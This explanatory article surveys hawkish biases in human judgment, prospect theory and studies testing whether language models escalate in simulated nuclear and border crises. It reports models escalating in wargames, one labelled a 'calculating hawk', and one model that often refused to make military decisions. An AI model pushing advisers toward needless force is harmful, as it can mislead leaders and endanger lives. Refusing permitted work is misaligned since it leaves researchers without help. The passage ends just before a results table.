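# Human hawkish biases and escalation by language models

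## What hawkish biases are and why they are looked for in language models

A hawkish bias is a systematic error of judgment that makes suspicion, hostility or force look like a better response to a conflict than it is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon proposed that nearly all the well-known errors of human judgment have this effect. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) gives the example of a national leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk, who distrusts the adversary and favours coercion, and a dove, who doubts that force will help and looks for a settlement. A leader with ordinary human biases will find the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments deserve.

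Researchers now look for the same errors in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they have often escalated, meaning they raised the level of hostility or violence, when researchers had them play states in simulated crises. Whether the escalation comes from the human writing is an open question. League and Dawson (2026) ran such a simulation between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they answered "We Don't Know" in the headline of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

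### The claim about people

Kahneman and Renshon use "hawkish" to mean "a propensity for suspicion, hostility and aggression in the conduct of conflict", together with less trust and cooperation once the parties discuss how to end it. A government that never uses force but rejects every fair offer is therefore hawkish in this sense.

Kahneman and Renshon use "bias" to mean an error that falls more often on one side than on the other. Drivers, for example, overrate their own skill far more often than they underrate it. Nobody can look up the correct answer to a decision about war, so Kahneman and Renshon treat the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer as the unbiased one. Historians can sometimes serve as this observer, although hindsight makes it too easy to find fault with leaders who can no longer defend themselves. A hawkish choice is therefore not necessarily biased, since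 some adversaries are dangerous and the observer may agree with the hawk.

The 2009 chapter lists seven biases.

| Bias | What it is | Effect in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Rating one's own abilities, control and prospects too highly | Both sides overrate their chances, which makes war and deadlocked talks more likely |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining what others do by their character and too little by their situation | An adversary's hostile acts look like fixed ill will, and one's own part in provoking them drops out of view |
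| Illusion of transparency | Overestimating how well others can read one's intentions | Leaders see no need to reassure an adversary and provoke it without meaning to |
| Loss aversion (with the endowment effect, the extra value people put on what they already own) | Giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size | Each side feels its own concessions more than the other's, so a fair exchange looks unfair |
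| Risk-seeking in losses | Preferring a gamble to a sure loss | The losing side refuses to settle and the war drags on |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treating an outcome as certain when it depends on an earlier event that may never happen | Leaders plan as if war were coming and refuse concessions that would hurt them only in a war |
| Reactive devaluation | Rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it | Workable offers fail |

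Loss aversion, risk-seeking in losses and pseudo-certainty, three of the seven biases, all come from Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky on choice under risk, which is best known for prospect theory (1979). Evidence against that work would therefore weaken all three rows of the table.

The claim has changed somewhat since it first appeared. In *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Kahneman and Renshon listed the biases found in forty years of psychological research and concluded, to their surprise, that "All the biases in our list favor hawks". They argued that these biases make wars more likely to begin and harder to end. The article drew immediate objections. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, a blog post on the debate, records the conservative writer Matthew Continetti's reply that doves show the same biases just as often. In their 2009 chapter, Kahneman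 and Renshon replaced "all" with "almost without exception". The chapter's closing pages call the pattern nothing stronger than "intriguing" and describe it as a chance observation for which the two had found no deep reason.

Kahneman and Renshon revised the chapter in 2017 as *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making*. They kept the definition of "hawkish" and added newer literature, including experiments with members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and a study of political and military leaders. These additions bear on a weakness of the 2009 chapter, whose evidence came from experiments that did not involve conflict. Kahneman and Renshon had acknowledged this at the time and assumed that the biases would carry over to conflict because they are general features of the mind.

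Other researchers then adopted the label. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on whether groups weaken or strengthen such biases. Two concerned biases from the table, reactive devaluation and risk-seeking in losses. The other concerned intentionality bias, the habit of judging a harmful event to be more deliberate than the evidence warrants, especially when the harm is severe. It is related to the fundamental attribution error but has no separate entry in the 2009 list.

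### What the claim does not cover

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged the limits of their idea. They wrote that neither psychology nor decision science can supply a theory of war between states, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a theory of choices between gambles to predict what national leaders do, because too many other factors are involved. Even after the fact, nobody can prove that a bias was at fault in a particular decision. A historian can at most treat each bias as a hypothesis and check it against what the leaders believed, wanted and feared at the time.

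Kahneman and Renshon say the biases offer a set of "templates", which they compare to the training of a histologist, who studies tissue under a microscope. Cancer cells of one type do not all look alike, and a beginner cannot pick them out, but someone who has seen many labelled examples can. Likewise, a reader who knows about the fundamental attribution error will expect the parties to a quarrel to underestimate how far they provoked each other, and will know what to look for in the records.

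In the 2007 article they defended some deliberate hawkishness, arguing that it is reasonable to want much better than even odds before accepting a dangerous adversary's promises. The chapter gives the example of the 1930s, when more politicians should have attributed Hitler's conduct to his character and fewer to Germany's treatment after the First World War. Their complaint is about suspicion beyond what prudence justifies. This excess is hard to measure in a real crisis. It is easier to measure in an experiment, because the experimenter can hold the facts constant, change only how a choice is described or who proposed it, and see whether the answers change.

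### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. It can produce an answer, an essay or an order to a fleet by repeating that step. Engineers build a network with a vast number of adjustable connections rather than writing rules by hand. They show the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever a prediction is wrong.

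The first stage of this training is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. If it is given the opening of a story in which one state sends another an ultimatum, it continues the story in a way that resembles the writing it learned from, which may include diplomatic history, thrillers and generals' memoirs.

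Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions and behaves as its developer wants. Developers may train it further on chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. A hawkish pattern could therefore come from the human text the base model learned from, and post-training could weaken that pattern, leave it unchanged or add a new one.

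*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one reason to expect human-like errors from language models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". If the Assistant resembles a character in a human story, it may well judge as a human character would. The essay comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In a summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is unsure how complete the account is. Post-training might give a model goals beyond those of any simulated character, and longer post-training might make future models less like characters.

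Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, recall an early argument for the opposite expectation, that models would be far more rational than people in economic choices because the text they learn from contains the rules of probability and sound inference as well as everyone's mistakes. Experiments soon found many human-like biases in models. But the argument has some merit, and a similar idea survives in the hope that a machine could advise on war without emotion or prejudice.

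### What a crisis simulation is

A crisis simulation, or wargame, is a game in which players act as states or as advisers to state leaders in an invented conflict. A wargame designer at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, says the academic definition requires human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, but concedes that the name has historically covered much more, from discussions around a table to board games. Strategists rely on such games because, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, there have been no nuclear wars between states to study. The same commentary stresses that the games have produced data about humans. Players draw on their professional knowledge, their beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by career and culture. A language model playing the same role has had no career, and anything it draws on comes from its training.

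*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a game in which two language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not agree. The actions range from total surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and both sides move at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaces the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that suffered the accident knows it was one. Payne designed the game partly to see whether models misperceive their adversaries in the way human leaders do.

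No people played in Payne's tournament, which limits what it can show about human bias. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. It took four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students and gave six models the same briefings and the same menus of economic, security and political actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a third format, with single questions instead of a game. It asked eight models about nuclear policy, with answers in the crisis scenarios ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

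Such tests matter because models are already entering defence work. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of commitment to human control over nuclear use, but that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people in control. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a small example, an April 2025 war game that paired six human players with AI agents. Kahneman and Renshon describe hawkish biases in leaders who listen to advisers. A model is more likely to be one of the advisers, and if it had a hawkish bias too, the leader hearing its advice would already be inclined to agree.

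### Four possible answers

It helps to keep hawkish behaviour apart from hawkish bias. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) passed on the label "calculating hawk" for Claude, with the caution that the scenarios were extreme. The label describes how a model behaved. To find a bias, a researcher needs a treatment effect, which is the average difference in answers caused by changing one thing in an experiment:

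treatment effect = average answer with the change − average answer without it

Suppose a scenario asks people whether to order a military strike. One group of 100 reads a gain frame, which describes the choice by what may be saved. Another 100 read a loss frame, which describes the same choice by what may be lost. If 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second order the strike (these numbers are invented), the treatment effect is the difference, 20 percentage points. Researchers can run the same two versions many times on a model, and the result might support any of four answers.

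**Models copy the human pattern.** The model would order the strike in about 40 and 60 runs out of 100. One such match could be luck, so supporting this answer requires effects of about the human size across several biases, and they should grow and shrink under the same conditions as in people. If the answer is right, a model should also follow its examples. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this by giving models made-up reports of experiments in which people either avoided losses or chased gains. A model that copies should lean the same way as the people in the report. If it stops copying once the copied choice leads to worse results, imitation alone doesn't explain its behavior.

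**Models may share the direction of the human pattern but not its size or triggers.** A model might go from 40 strikes to 46, or from 40 to 90. It might also react to a wording detail that people ignore. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reran the three experiments of Kertzer and colleagues on models and used two standards for a match. The looser one requires only that the human and model effects point the same way. The stricter one requires both effects to be clearly positive, both clearly negative, or both too weak to classify as either. Neither requires the effects to be equally large, so a model can meet both standards and still fall well short of copying the human pattern. A match between two weak effects is also poor evidence of a shared bias.

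**Models have tendencies of their own.** If a model chose to strike 60 times in the gain frame and 40 times in the loss frame, that would be a machine-specific tendency, because it runs against the human pattern. A strong reaction to a change that doesn't affect people would be another. Chance and format can produce false examples, so Jensen and colleagues count a tendency only if it persists when the question is repeated and the options are reordered. When they asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. An average over many runs can be steady even when single answers vary, so one striking transcript is weak evidence of a tendency.

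**Models are more cautious than people.** This answer is about how much force models use, not the size of the treatment effect. A model that orders 10 strikes in the gain frame and 30 in the loss frame is far more restrained than the people in the example, but its framing effect is as large as theirs. Lower force in both frames and across many scenarios would favour this answer, but establishing it requires a comparison with people who faced the same scenarios. A cautious model could still have poor judgment, since Kahneman and Renshon's uninvolved observer could find it too trusting, just as the observer can find a leader too suspicious.

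The last answer can be true alongside any of the other three, and a single model may match people on one bias but not on another.

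## Whether human biases really favour hawks

All four answers compare models with people, so they can be no more reliable than the evidence about people. Kahneman and Renshon made two independent claims. The first is that the common biases favour hawkish choices. The second is that these biases affect the people who decide on war and peace, not just volunteers in psychology experiments. Critics disputed the first claim as soon as the 2007 article appeared, and political scientists have since gathered better evidence on the second.

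### Doves make the same mistakes

Matthew Continetti gave the fundamental attribution error as an example of a bias that doves share. As Opinio Juris relays his argument, hawks take an adversary's hostility at face value, and doves do the same with its docility. Both explain behaviour by character, but they focus on different behaviour. If that is right, knowing that a leader is prone to the error doesn't tell us whether a hawkish or dovish adviser will persuade them.

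The 2009 chapter contains an answer to Continetti, though it isn't addressed to him. Kahneman and Renshon cite experiments in which people attributed the good actions of those they liked, and the bad actions of those they disliked, to character. They attributed actions that broke this pattern to passing circumstances. A friendly gesture from an enemy breaks the pattern, so the leader decides that the enemy had no choice. A leader will take an adversary's docility at face value only if he or she already thinks fairly well of that adversary. The error therefore favours hawks between enemies, but it could easily make a government too trusting of a partner it has come to like. This claim is narrower than the one in the 2007 article, because here the bias feeds hostility that already exists.

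The claim about the two advisers still holds even if dovish advisers are just as biased as hawkish ones, because it is about the leader who listens to them.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias took their side in the same exchange, arguing that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes, either for both sides, as in the First World War, or for at least one, as for Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War. This is weaker evidence of hawkish bias than it looks, because most wars have a loser who would have done better to settle, and even a well-judged gamble can lose. Counting wars also misses the opposite error, because there may be no war to count when a government concedes too much or fails to fight when it should.

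### Loss aversion can restrain an attacker

Loss aversion makes people cling to what they have. Kahneman and Renshon report that when Harvard University added new health plans for its staff, new employees chose freely among them, but existing employees mostly kept their old plan, whatever the advantages of the others. The political scientist Jack Levy has stressed that states may behave the same way, working harder to keep territory or influence than to gain more. This bias towards the status quo should make some attacks less likely.

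Some invented numbers show how. A leader is considering an attack with a 60% chance of gaining 20 units of territory and a 40% chance of losing 20. A leader who weighs gains and losses equally will attack, because the expected value is positive. A leader who counts every loss double will not:

equal weights: 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = +4

losses doubled: 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4

The first leader needs a better than even chance of winning to attack. The second, who is loss-averse, needs better than two in three, so loss aversion prevents a war when the chance of winning is between those two thresholds.

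The restraint depends on what the leader regards as normal. Suppose the state lost those 20 units in an earlier war and still thinks of them as its own. Doing nothing now feels like a loss of 20, which counts as −40. Attacking offers a 60% chance of recovering them and a 40% chance of being 40 units short, which comes to 0.4 × −80, or −32, so the same leader now attacks at the same odds. Kahneman and Renshon think this situation is common because people get used to a gain almost at once but are slow to accept a loss, so after a conquest both the new owner and the old one may regard the territory as theirs.

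A formal model also supports this view. In standard bargaining theory, fighting is wasteful, so two states should be able to find a division that both prefer to war, unless one has private information or cannot be trusted to keep a deal. Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, added the biases of prospect theory to such a model and found that war could become unavoidable without either of those problems. This result required both the biases and conflicting reference points, meaning that the two sides disagree about what counts as a loss.

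There is also some evidence from real policy. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against foreign trade practices. American policymakers showed more resolve when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a new gain. Trade disputes are very different from war, but the result fits Levy's view that states try harder to defend what they have than to expand.

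Loss aversion favours peace where both sides accept the existing line between them and conflict where they don't. The term "hawkish" is also ambiguous, because it covers both using force and refusing to make concessions. A loss-averse government on a quiet border may be less likely to attack but also less likely to sign a treaty, and whether to call that hawkish is a matter of choice.

### Optimism can attach to peace

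Kahneman and Renshon say that optimism favours aggression once a conflict exists or one side is already considering hostile action. They concede that its effect is less clear in a tense situation that could still lead to either war or peace, because leaders can be too hopeful about a settlement. They add only that optimism in negotiations does not always produce good outcomes.

The effect probably depends on what the optimist is hopeful about. In an experiment cited in the chapter, negotiators who overrated their own bargaining position conceded less and reached deadlock more often. A negotiator who overrates the other side's goodwill should concede more. The 2003 Iraq War is a more complicated case. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) note in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* that American officials expected Iraqis to greet their troops as liberators, which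 is the optimism that Kahneman and Renshon had in mind. But Saddam Hussein also failed to grasp that the United States would go to war unless he credibly showed that he had dismantled his weapons. Hawks usually overestimate threats, but Saddam refused to give way because he underestimated one.

### How the seven got onto the list

If the biases were independent and each were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all seven favouring hawks would be 1 in 128. But the seven are not independent. Three come from prospect theory, and counting them as one leaves five, which raises the chance to 1 in 32. The fundamental attribution error and reactive devaluation both involve thinking the worst of an adversary, so there may be fewer than five independent biases.

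A bigger difficulty is that such a calculation assumes a list fixed in advance. Kahneman and Renshon noticed the pattern while drawing up a list of biases, and they also decided whether each bias favours hawks or doves. The chapter gives no rule for either choosing the biases or classifying them. Status quo bias is the best candidate for a dovish entry, but it has no row of its own and appears in the chapter as a consequence of loss aversion.

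Another possible dovish bias appears in experiments on cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point to research showing that policymakers and the public are often more trusting in such games than a theory of self-interested players predicts. Judged against that theory, their trust is an error in the dovish direction, but an uninvolved observer of the kind Kahneman and Renshon use might call it good judgment, since players who trust each other end up better off. The list of biases would look different if its compilers had judged every choice against the theory.

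None of this proves that the pattern results from which biases were selected. A proper test would start from someone else's catalogue of biases and have judges who didn't know the hypothesis sort them by whether they favour hawks or doves.

### Suspicion is sometimes right

Critics of doves cite the 1930s, and Kahneman and Renshon accept that example. But they also point to Israeli hawks, who fought hard against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt under the Camp David Accords of 1978. They think the decades of peace that followed suggest those hawks were wrong. Such examples settle little, because each side can find advisers who were proved right, and a leader can turn out to be right despite reasoning badly.

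Whether suspicion is a bias depends on how much of it the facts justify. Suppose that failing to recognise a dangerous adversary does 20 times as much harm as a needless confrontation with a harmless one, and count the harm of that confrontation as 1. If one adversary in ten is dangerous, trusting all of them does an average harm of 2 per case (0.1 × 20), while distrusting all of them does 0.9 (0.9 × 1). An uninvolved observer would recommend distrust, even though it will be mistaken nine times out of ten. With this ratio of harms, distrust is the better policy whenever more than about one adversary in 21 is dangerous. A leader who believes that the figure is one in ten when it is really one in fifty has a hawkish bias, but a leader who has an accurate estimate and is merely cautious does not, although the two behave identically from outside.

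The numbers don't include the effect of distrust on the adversary. Kahneman and Renshon write that beliefs in an enemy's hostile intentions tend to be self-fulfilling. If confrontation makes some harmless adversaries dangerous, distrust does more harm than the calculation shows. The leader may never find this out, because the hostility that follows seems to confirm the original suspicion.

### Whether a bias can be an advantage

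The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a letter to *Foreign Policy*, reproduced in *Disagreement Case Study*. Hanson argued that false beliefs do not always lead to bad results. The best salespeople believe in their product whatever its quality, and the best lawyers believe that a guilty client is innocent. Biases may have evolved because they instantly signal resolve and ability to others, and nations might be better off with them too. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, Hanson granted that war is bad for the world but thought the relevant question was whether a bias towards war is bad for the nation that has the bias.

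Kahneman and Renshon replied that human minds evolved when people lived in bands of fewer than 100. Even if the biases once produced the right amount of aggression towards neighbouring bands, they saw no reason to expect the same in an age of nuclear weapons. Hanson complained that this missed the point, since the letter had allowed that people could be too biased or not biased enough. He eventually gave about even odds that the hawkish bias is more adaptation than error. He assigned half of that probability to a suggestion by the economist Bryan Caplan that hawkish talk helps the speaker rather than the group, because others take it as a sign of loyalty.

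The political scientist Dominic Johnson made the fullest case for useful biases in *Strategic Instincts* (2020), which argues that overconfidence, the fundamental attribution error and favouritism towards one's own group can bring strategic advantages in international politics. Overconfidence, for instance, can keep a weaker side fighting for a cause it would have abandoned if it had judged its chances soberly.

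The best short answer seems to come from a reader of Hanson's first post, who said that a bias is a failure of accuracy even when it helps. That answer is only partly enough under the definition used here, which takes an informed observer as the standard, because an observer who cared only about one nation's success might approve of some overconfidence. But overconfidence helps a nation by making the other side back down, and neither side backs down when both are overconfident. Kahneman and Renshon were originally worried about a bias that leaders on both sides share. Caplan's suggestion is harder for a defender of useful biases to answer, because it describes advisers who gain from sounding tough while their country is harmed.

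### Whether the biases reach those who decide

Serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel made these errors too, despite having more practice and more at stake than ordinary people. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same kinds of decision tasks to politicians and citizens. In one task, people voted on whether to extend a small loan programme, and the researchers varied the description between groups to see whether money already spent affected the vote. Politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue the programme because of past spending. They also stuck more closely to whatever option the researchers presented as the status quo, and the wording of a risky choice strongly affected them.

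These results undermine the assumption that office filters out bias, but they give weaker support to the claim that human biases favour hawks. Throwing good money after bad resembles a losing side's refusal to stop fighting, but attachment to the status quo can hold an attacker back. Decisions about a loan programme may also differ from decisions about war.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer, the political scientist who led the group experiments described earlier, pooled experiments run on both elites and the public. Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes did differ, much of the gap came from demographic differences such as age, sex and education, rather than from special expertise.

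Leaders also listen to advisers, and there is evidence on this from real decisions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Judging how hawkish the 1,134 participants were by what they said in the meetings would have made the argument circular, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from biographical facts such as party and military service. They did this with a statistical model trained to predict, from those facts, how foreign policy elites had answered Cold War survey questions about the use of force.

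In a sample of the meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions sought information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Groups with more hawkish advisers also made more conflictual choices towards adversaries, even when compared with other groups under the same president.

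However, presidents don't pick their advisers at random, and a president who expects a confrontation may invite more generals. Jost and colleagues used statistical controls to account for this, but controls are less reliable than random assignment. The hawkishness scores are also predicted from a person's background, so they will be too high for a general who has turned against war.

### A hawkish disposition is not a hawkish bias

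Jost and colleagues measured a disposition, a lasting view about how desirable and effective force is. People can hold such a view for good reasons. The meetings produced 950 decisions towards adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual and 248 cooperative. This imbalance doesn't show a bias either, because nobody knows how many of the 702 an uninvolved observer would have endorsed.

The results also do not show that presidents found hawks too persuasive. Even if a president gave every adviser equal weight, decisions would become more conflictual as the share of hawks among the advisers rose. Kahneman and Renshon's claim requires that a hawk influence the president more than an equally well-informed dove with an equally good case. The archive cannot test that, but it does show that advice affects decisions enough for such a bias to have consequences.

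The same distinction applies to language models. Telling a model to play a hawkish general gives it a disposition, so its choice of force is weak evidence about its judgment.

### Which people to compare models with

Ordinary members of the public are the most practical baseline, because researchers can recruit thousands of them and give a model exactly the same text. Kertzer's reassessment suggests that treatment effects among the public are a reasonable guide to those among elites, although the politicians' response to past spending suggests that lay subjects may understate some biases. The public is a less reliable guide to the overall level of force. A sample of the public differs from a cabinet in age, sex and education, so it may order more or fewer strikes for reasons unrelated to bias.

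Kahneman and Renshon mention a study in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians did. A model might therefore look underconfident compared with Canadians but normal compared with Japanese people, so a paper that reports a match with "humans" should specify which humans.

Experts are the better comparison for judging whether a model would make a good adviser, since it would assist or replace them. But experts can be biased too. Studies cited in the 2009 chapter found that long-time traders of sports memorabilia showed little of the usual reluctance to part with what they owned, while professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students. Experience seems to reduce some biases but not others, so researchers have to test experts on each bias separately.

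The original claim is about leaders, who are the hardest people to compare with models. There are few of them, they rarely take part in experiments, and researchers can't rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with the options described differently. Leaders also decide inside institutions, so a single model answering alone is a poor match for a president with a national security staff. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that governments design these institutions partly to curb individual bias, for example by ensuring that competing views are heard, although Kertzer and colleagues found in their experiments that groups were as biased as individuals.

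A sample of the public is therefore usually enough for checking whether models copy human biases, but testing a claim that models are more cautious than the people they would advise or replace requires experts or officials. In both cases researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average, because, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues stress, even people in similar positions differ in their beliefs and in how they decide. Five hundred runs of one model are closer to one person answering 500 times than to 500 people, and they can reproduce the human average while missing both the hawks and the doves.

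## Loss aversion and risk-taking by the losing side

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain results. Three of the seven hawkish biases come from it, and researchers can fit its equations to both people and language models. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome much less by the total they end up with than by whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now or think they ought to have.

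### The theory in two equations

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that many later studies use. A value function turns each gain or loss into a number for how much it matters to the person:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x is zero or more)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x is below zero)

Here x is the change from the reference point, in dollars, and v(x) is its subjective value. The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly additional dollars come to matter less. Every dollar counts equally if α is 1, but if α is below 1, going from $900 to $1,000 matters less than going from $0 to $100. The multiplier λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. A person with a λ of 1 weighs gains and losses equally, while one with a λ of 2 weighs a loss twice as much as an equal gain.

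A weighting function then turns the stated probability p into the weight w(p) that the person actually gives it:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ (gamma) is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. If it is lower, people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little, while a certain outcome still has a weight of 1. A gamble with a single possible gain or loss is worth w(p) × v(x).

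Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The students received a flat $25 and did not win or lose the money in the gambles.

Kahneman and Renshon apply the theory to a choice between a sure loss of $900 and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is $900 either way, yet a large majority of people take the gamble. The 1992 figures agree with them:

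sure loss: v(−900) = −2.25 × 900^0.88 ≈ −895

gamble: w(0.9) × v(−1,000) ≈ 0.775 × −982 ≈ −761

The gamble is preferred because its value is less negative. Most of the difference between the two values comes from the probability weighting. If the loss were weighted by its true probability of 0.9, the gamble would be worth −884, barely better than the sure loss. Kahneman and Renshon attribute the preference mainly to this "certainty effect", in which people give a sure loss its full weight but treat a 90% chance of a loss as if it were about 77%.

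Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because λ multiplies the values of both options. A person with a λ of 1 would value the sure loss at −398 and the gamble at −338, and would still gamble. So a leader or a model could gamble to escape defeat without being loss-averse. Measuring loss aversion requires gambles that mix a gain with a loss. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students such gambles, the typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202.

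The theory also has a dovish side that the list of hawkish biases omits, because it predicts risk-taking only when the loss is likely. A person with the 1992 values prefers a sure loss of $50 to a 5% chance of losing $1,000 (−70 against −109), because the weighting inflates the small chance of the larger loss. The students likewise took the risk in 87% of choices where the chance of a loss was at least one in two, and played safe in 80% of those where it was one in ten or less. The theory therefore predicts that a government close to defeat will gamble, but that one facing a small risk of catastrophe will be willing to give something up to avoid it.

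### Concessions and lost territory

In a classroom experiment by Kahneman and two colleagues, half the participants received a coffee mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The others named the amount of money they would find as attractive as a mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, but the owners named $7.12 on average and the others $3.50. This gap is called the endowment effect, and loss aversion explains it if owners experience selling the mug as a loss.

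Kahneman and Renshon apply the idea to negotiations, where each side counts its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. They call the result concession aversion. In disarmament, for example, a country feels a 10% cut in its own arsenal more than an equal cut in its adversary's. Under the 1992 values, a side that gives up something worth 10 units would need about 25 units in return to feel that it has broken even. The same is true of the other side, so both would reject an equal exchange.

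In their account, matters are worse because negotiators fear regretting a deal that turns out badly, and particularly dread having trusted an opponent who then cheats. But the endowment effect doesn't apply to goods that people hold in order to trade, so a government that seizes a province as a bargaining chip should be able to hand it back without much pain. Its opponent can't easily tell whether the province is a bargaining chip, however, and the government has every reason to pretend that it isn't.

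People adapt to gains faster than to losses. In the mug experiment, owners saw giving up their mugs as a loss after having them for only minutes. So when territory changes hands and the new owner means to keep it, both sides can feel that they stand to lose it, which makes gambling attractive to both.

Loss aversion most clearly encourages risk-taking on the losing side of a war, which can surrender and accept a sure loss or fight on with a small chance of avoiding it. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study of a hypothetical lawsuit in which people with a weak case were far more likely to continue costly, risky litigation if they stood to lose money than if they stood to gain it. They also concede that psychology is not the whole explanation. Leaders who give up may lose office or worse, and they may fare no worse if they fight on and lose later. Continuing a hopeless war can therefore serve a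 leader's interests while risking other people's lives, and an observer who looks only at the decision can't tell whether self-interest or bias led to it.

### Planning for a war that may never come

Pseudo-certainty arises in decisions with more than one stage. Kahneman and Renshon describe a game that ends with nothing 75% of the time and moves to a second stage the other 25%. Before the game starts, players must choose whether they would receive a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45 in the second stage, and 74% choose the sure $30.

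Another version has no stages and offers a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The odds are the same as before, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but now 58% prefer the $45. Prospect theory reproduces the switch if people in the staged game ignore the first stage and so treat the $30 as certain. With the 1992 values, a sure $30 scores 19.9 and an 80% chance of $45 scores 17.3, but a 25% chance of $30 scores 5.8 and a 20% chance of $45 scores 7.4.

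The war that may or may not break out is the first stage in Kahneman and Renshon's main example, Israel's decision about the Sinai Peninsula. Holding the Sinai kept Egyptian troops far from Israel's borders, so if war came it was certain to be valuable. The risk of defeat, however, depends on both stages:

chance of losing a war = chance that war occurs × chance of losing it if it does

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Israel faces a 50% chance of war if it keeps the Sinai and a 10% chance if it returns it. If war comes, Israel has a 10% chance of losing with the Sinai and a 30% chance without it. Someone who thinks only about the war itself would keep the land. But the overall chance of fighting and losing a war is 5% if Israel keeps the Sinai and 3% if it returns it, which favours returning it.

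The analogy with the money game is loose because the player can't change the 25% chance of reaching the second stage, whereas a treaty is supposed to change the chance of war. An Israeli hawk could also have accepted the formula but disputed the inputs, by arguing that Egypt would attack anyway. That would be a disagreement about facts, and pseudo-certainty would explain the hawk's position only if the hawk had never considered the chance of war.

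### Payne's crisis scenarios

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models gamble more when they are losing. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with and without its "thinking" mode, which makes it reason at length before answering. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make military decisions, so the sample may lack the most reluctant model.

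Payne wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have met them in training. Four were geopolitical: a naval crisis over disputed islands, a border dispute, the same border dispute in French, and a quarrel over a trade route. Three were civilian: a business merger, a career change and the last two minutes of a championship game. Each had a gain frame and a loss frame and offered three options, which in the crises were to negotiate, to match the adversary's forces or to escalate. Negotiating brought half a point of territory for certain, matching a 50% chance of one point and escalating a 25% chance of two. The expected value is 0.5 in every case:

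1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

Each model answered each version 25 times and explained its choice. That produced 1,000 geopolitical and 750 civilian decisions. A further 800 came from a version written in mathematical symbols, for a total of 2,550. (The paper's summary of the design lists only 400 of the mathematical decisions, but its results and its total both require 800.)

The table gives the percentage of answers, for all five models together, that chose the safe, middle and riskiest option.

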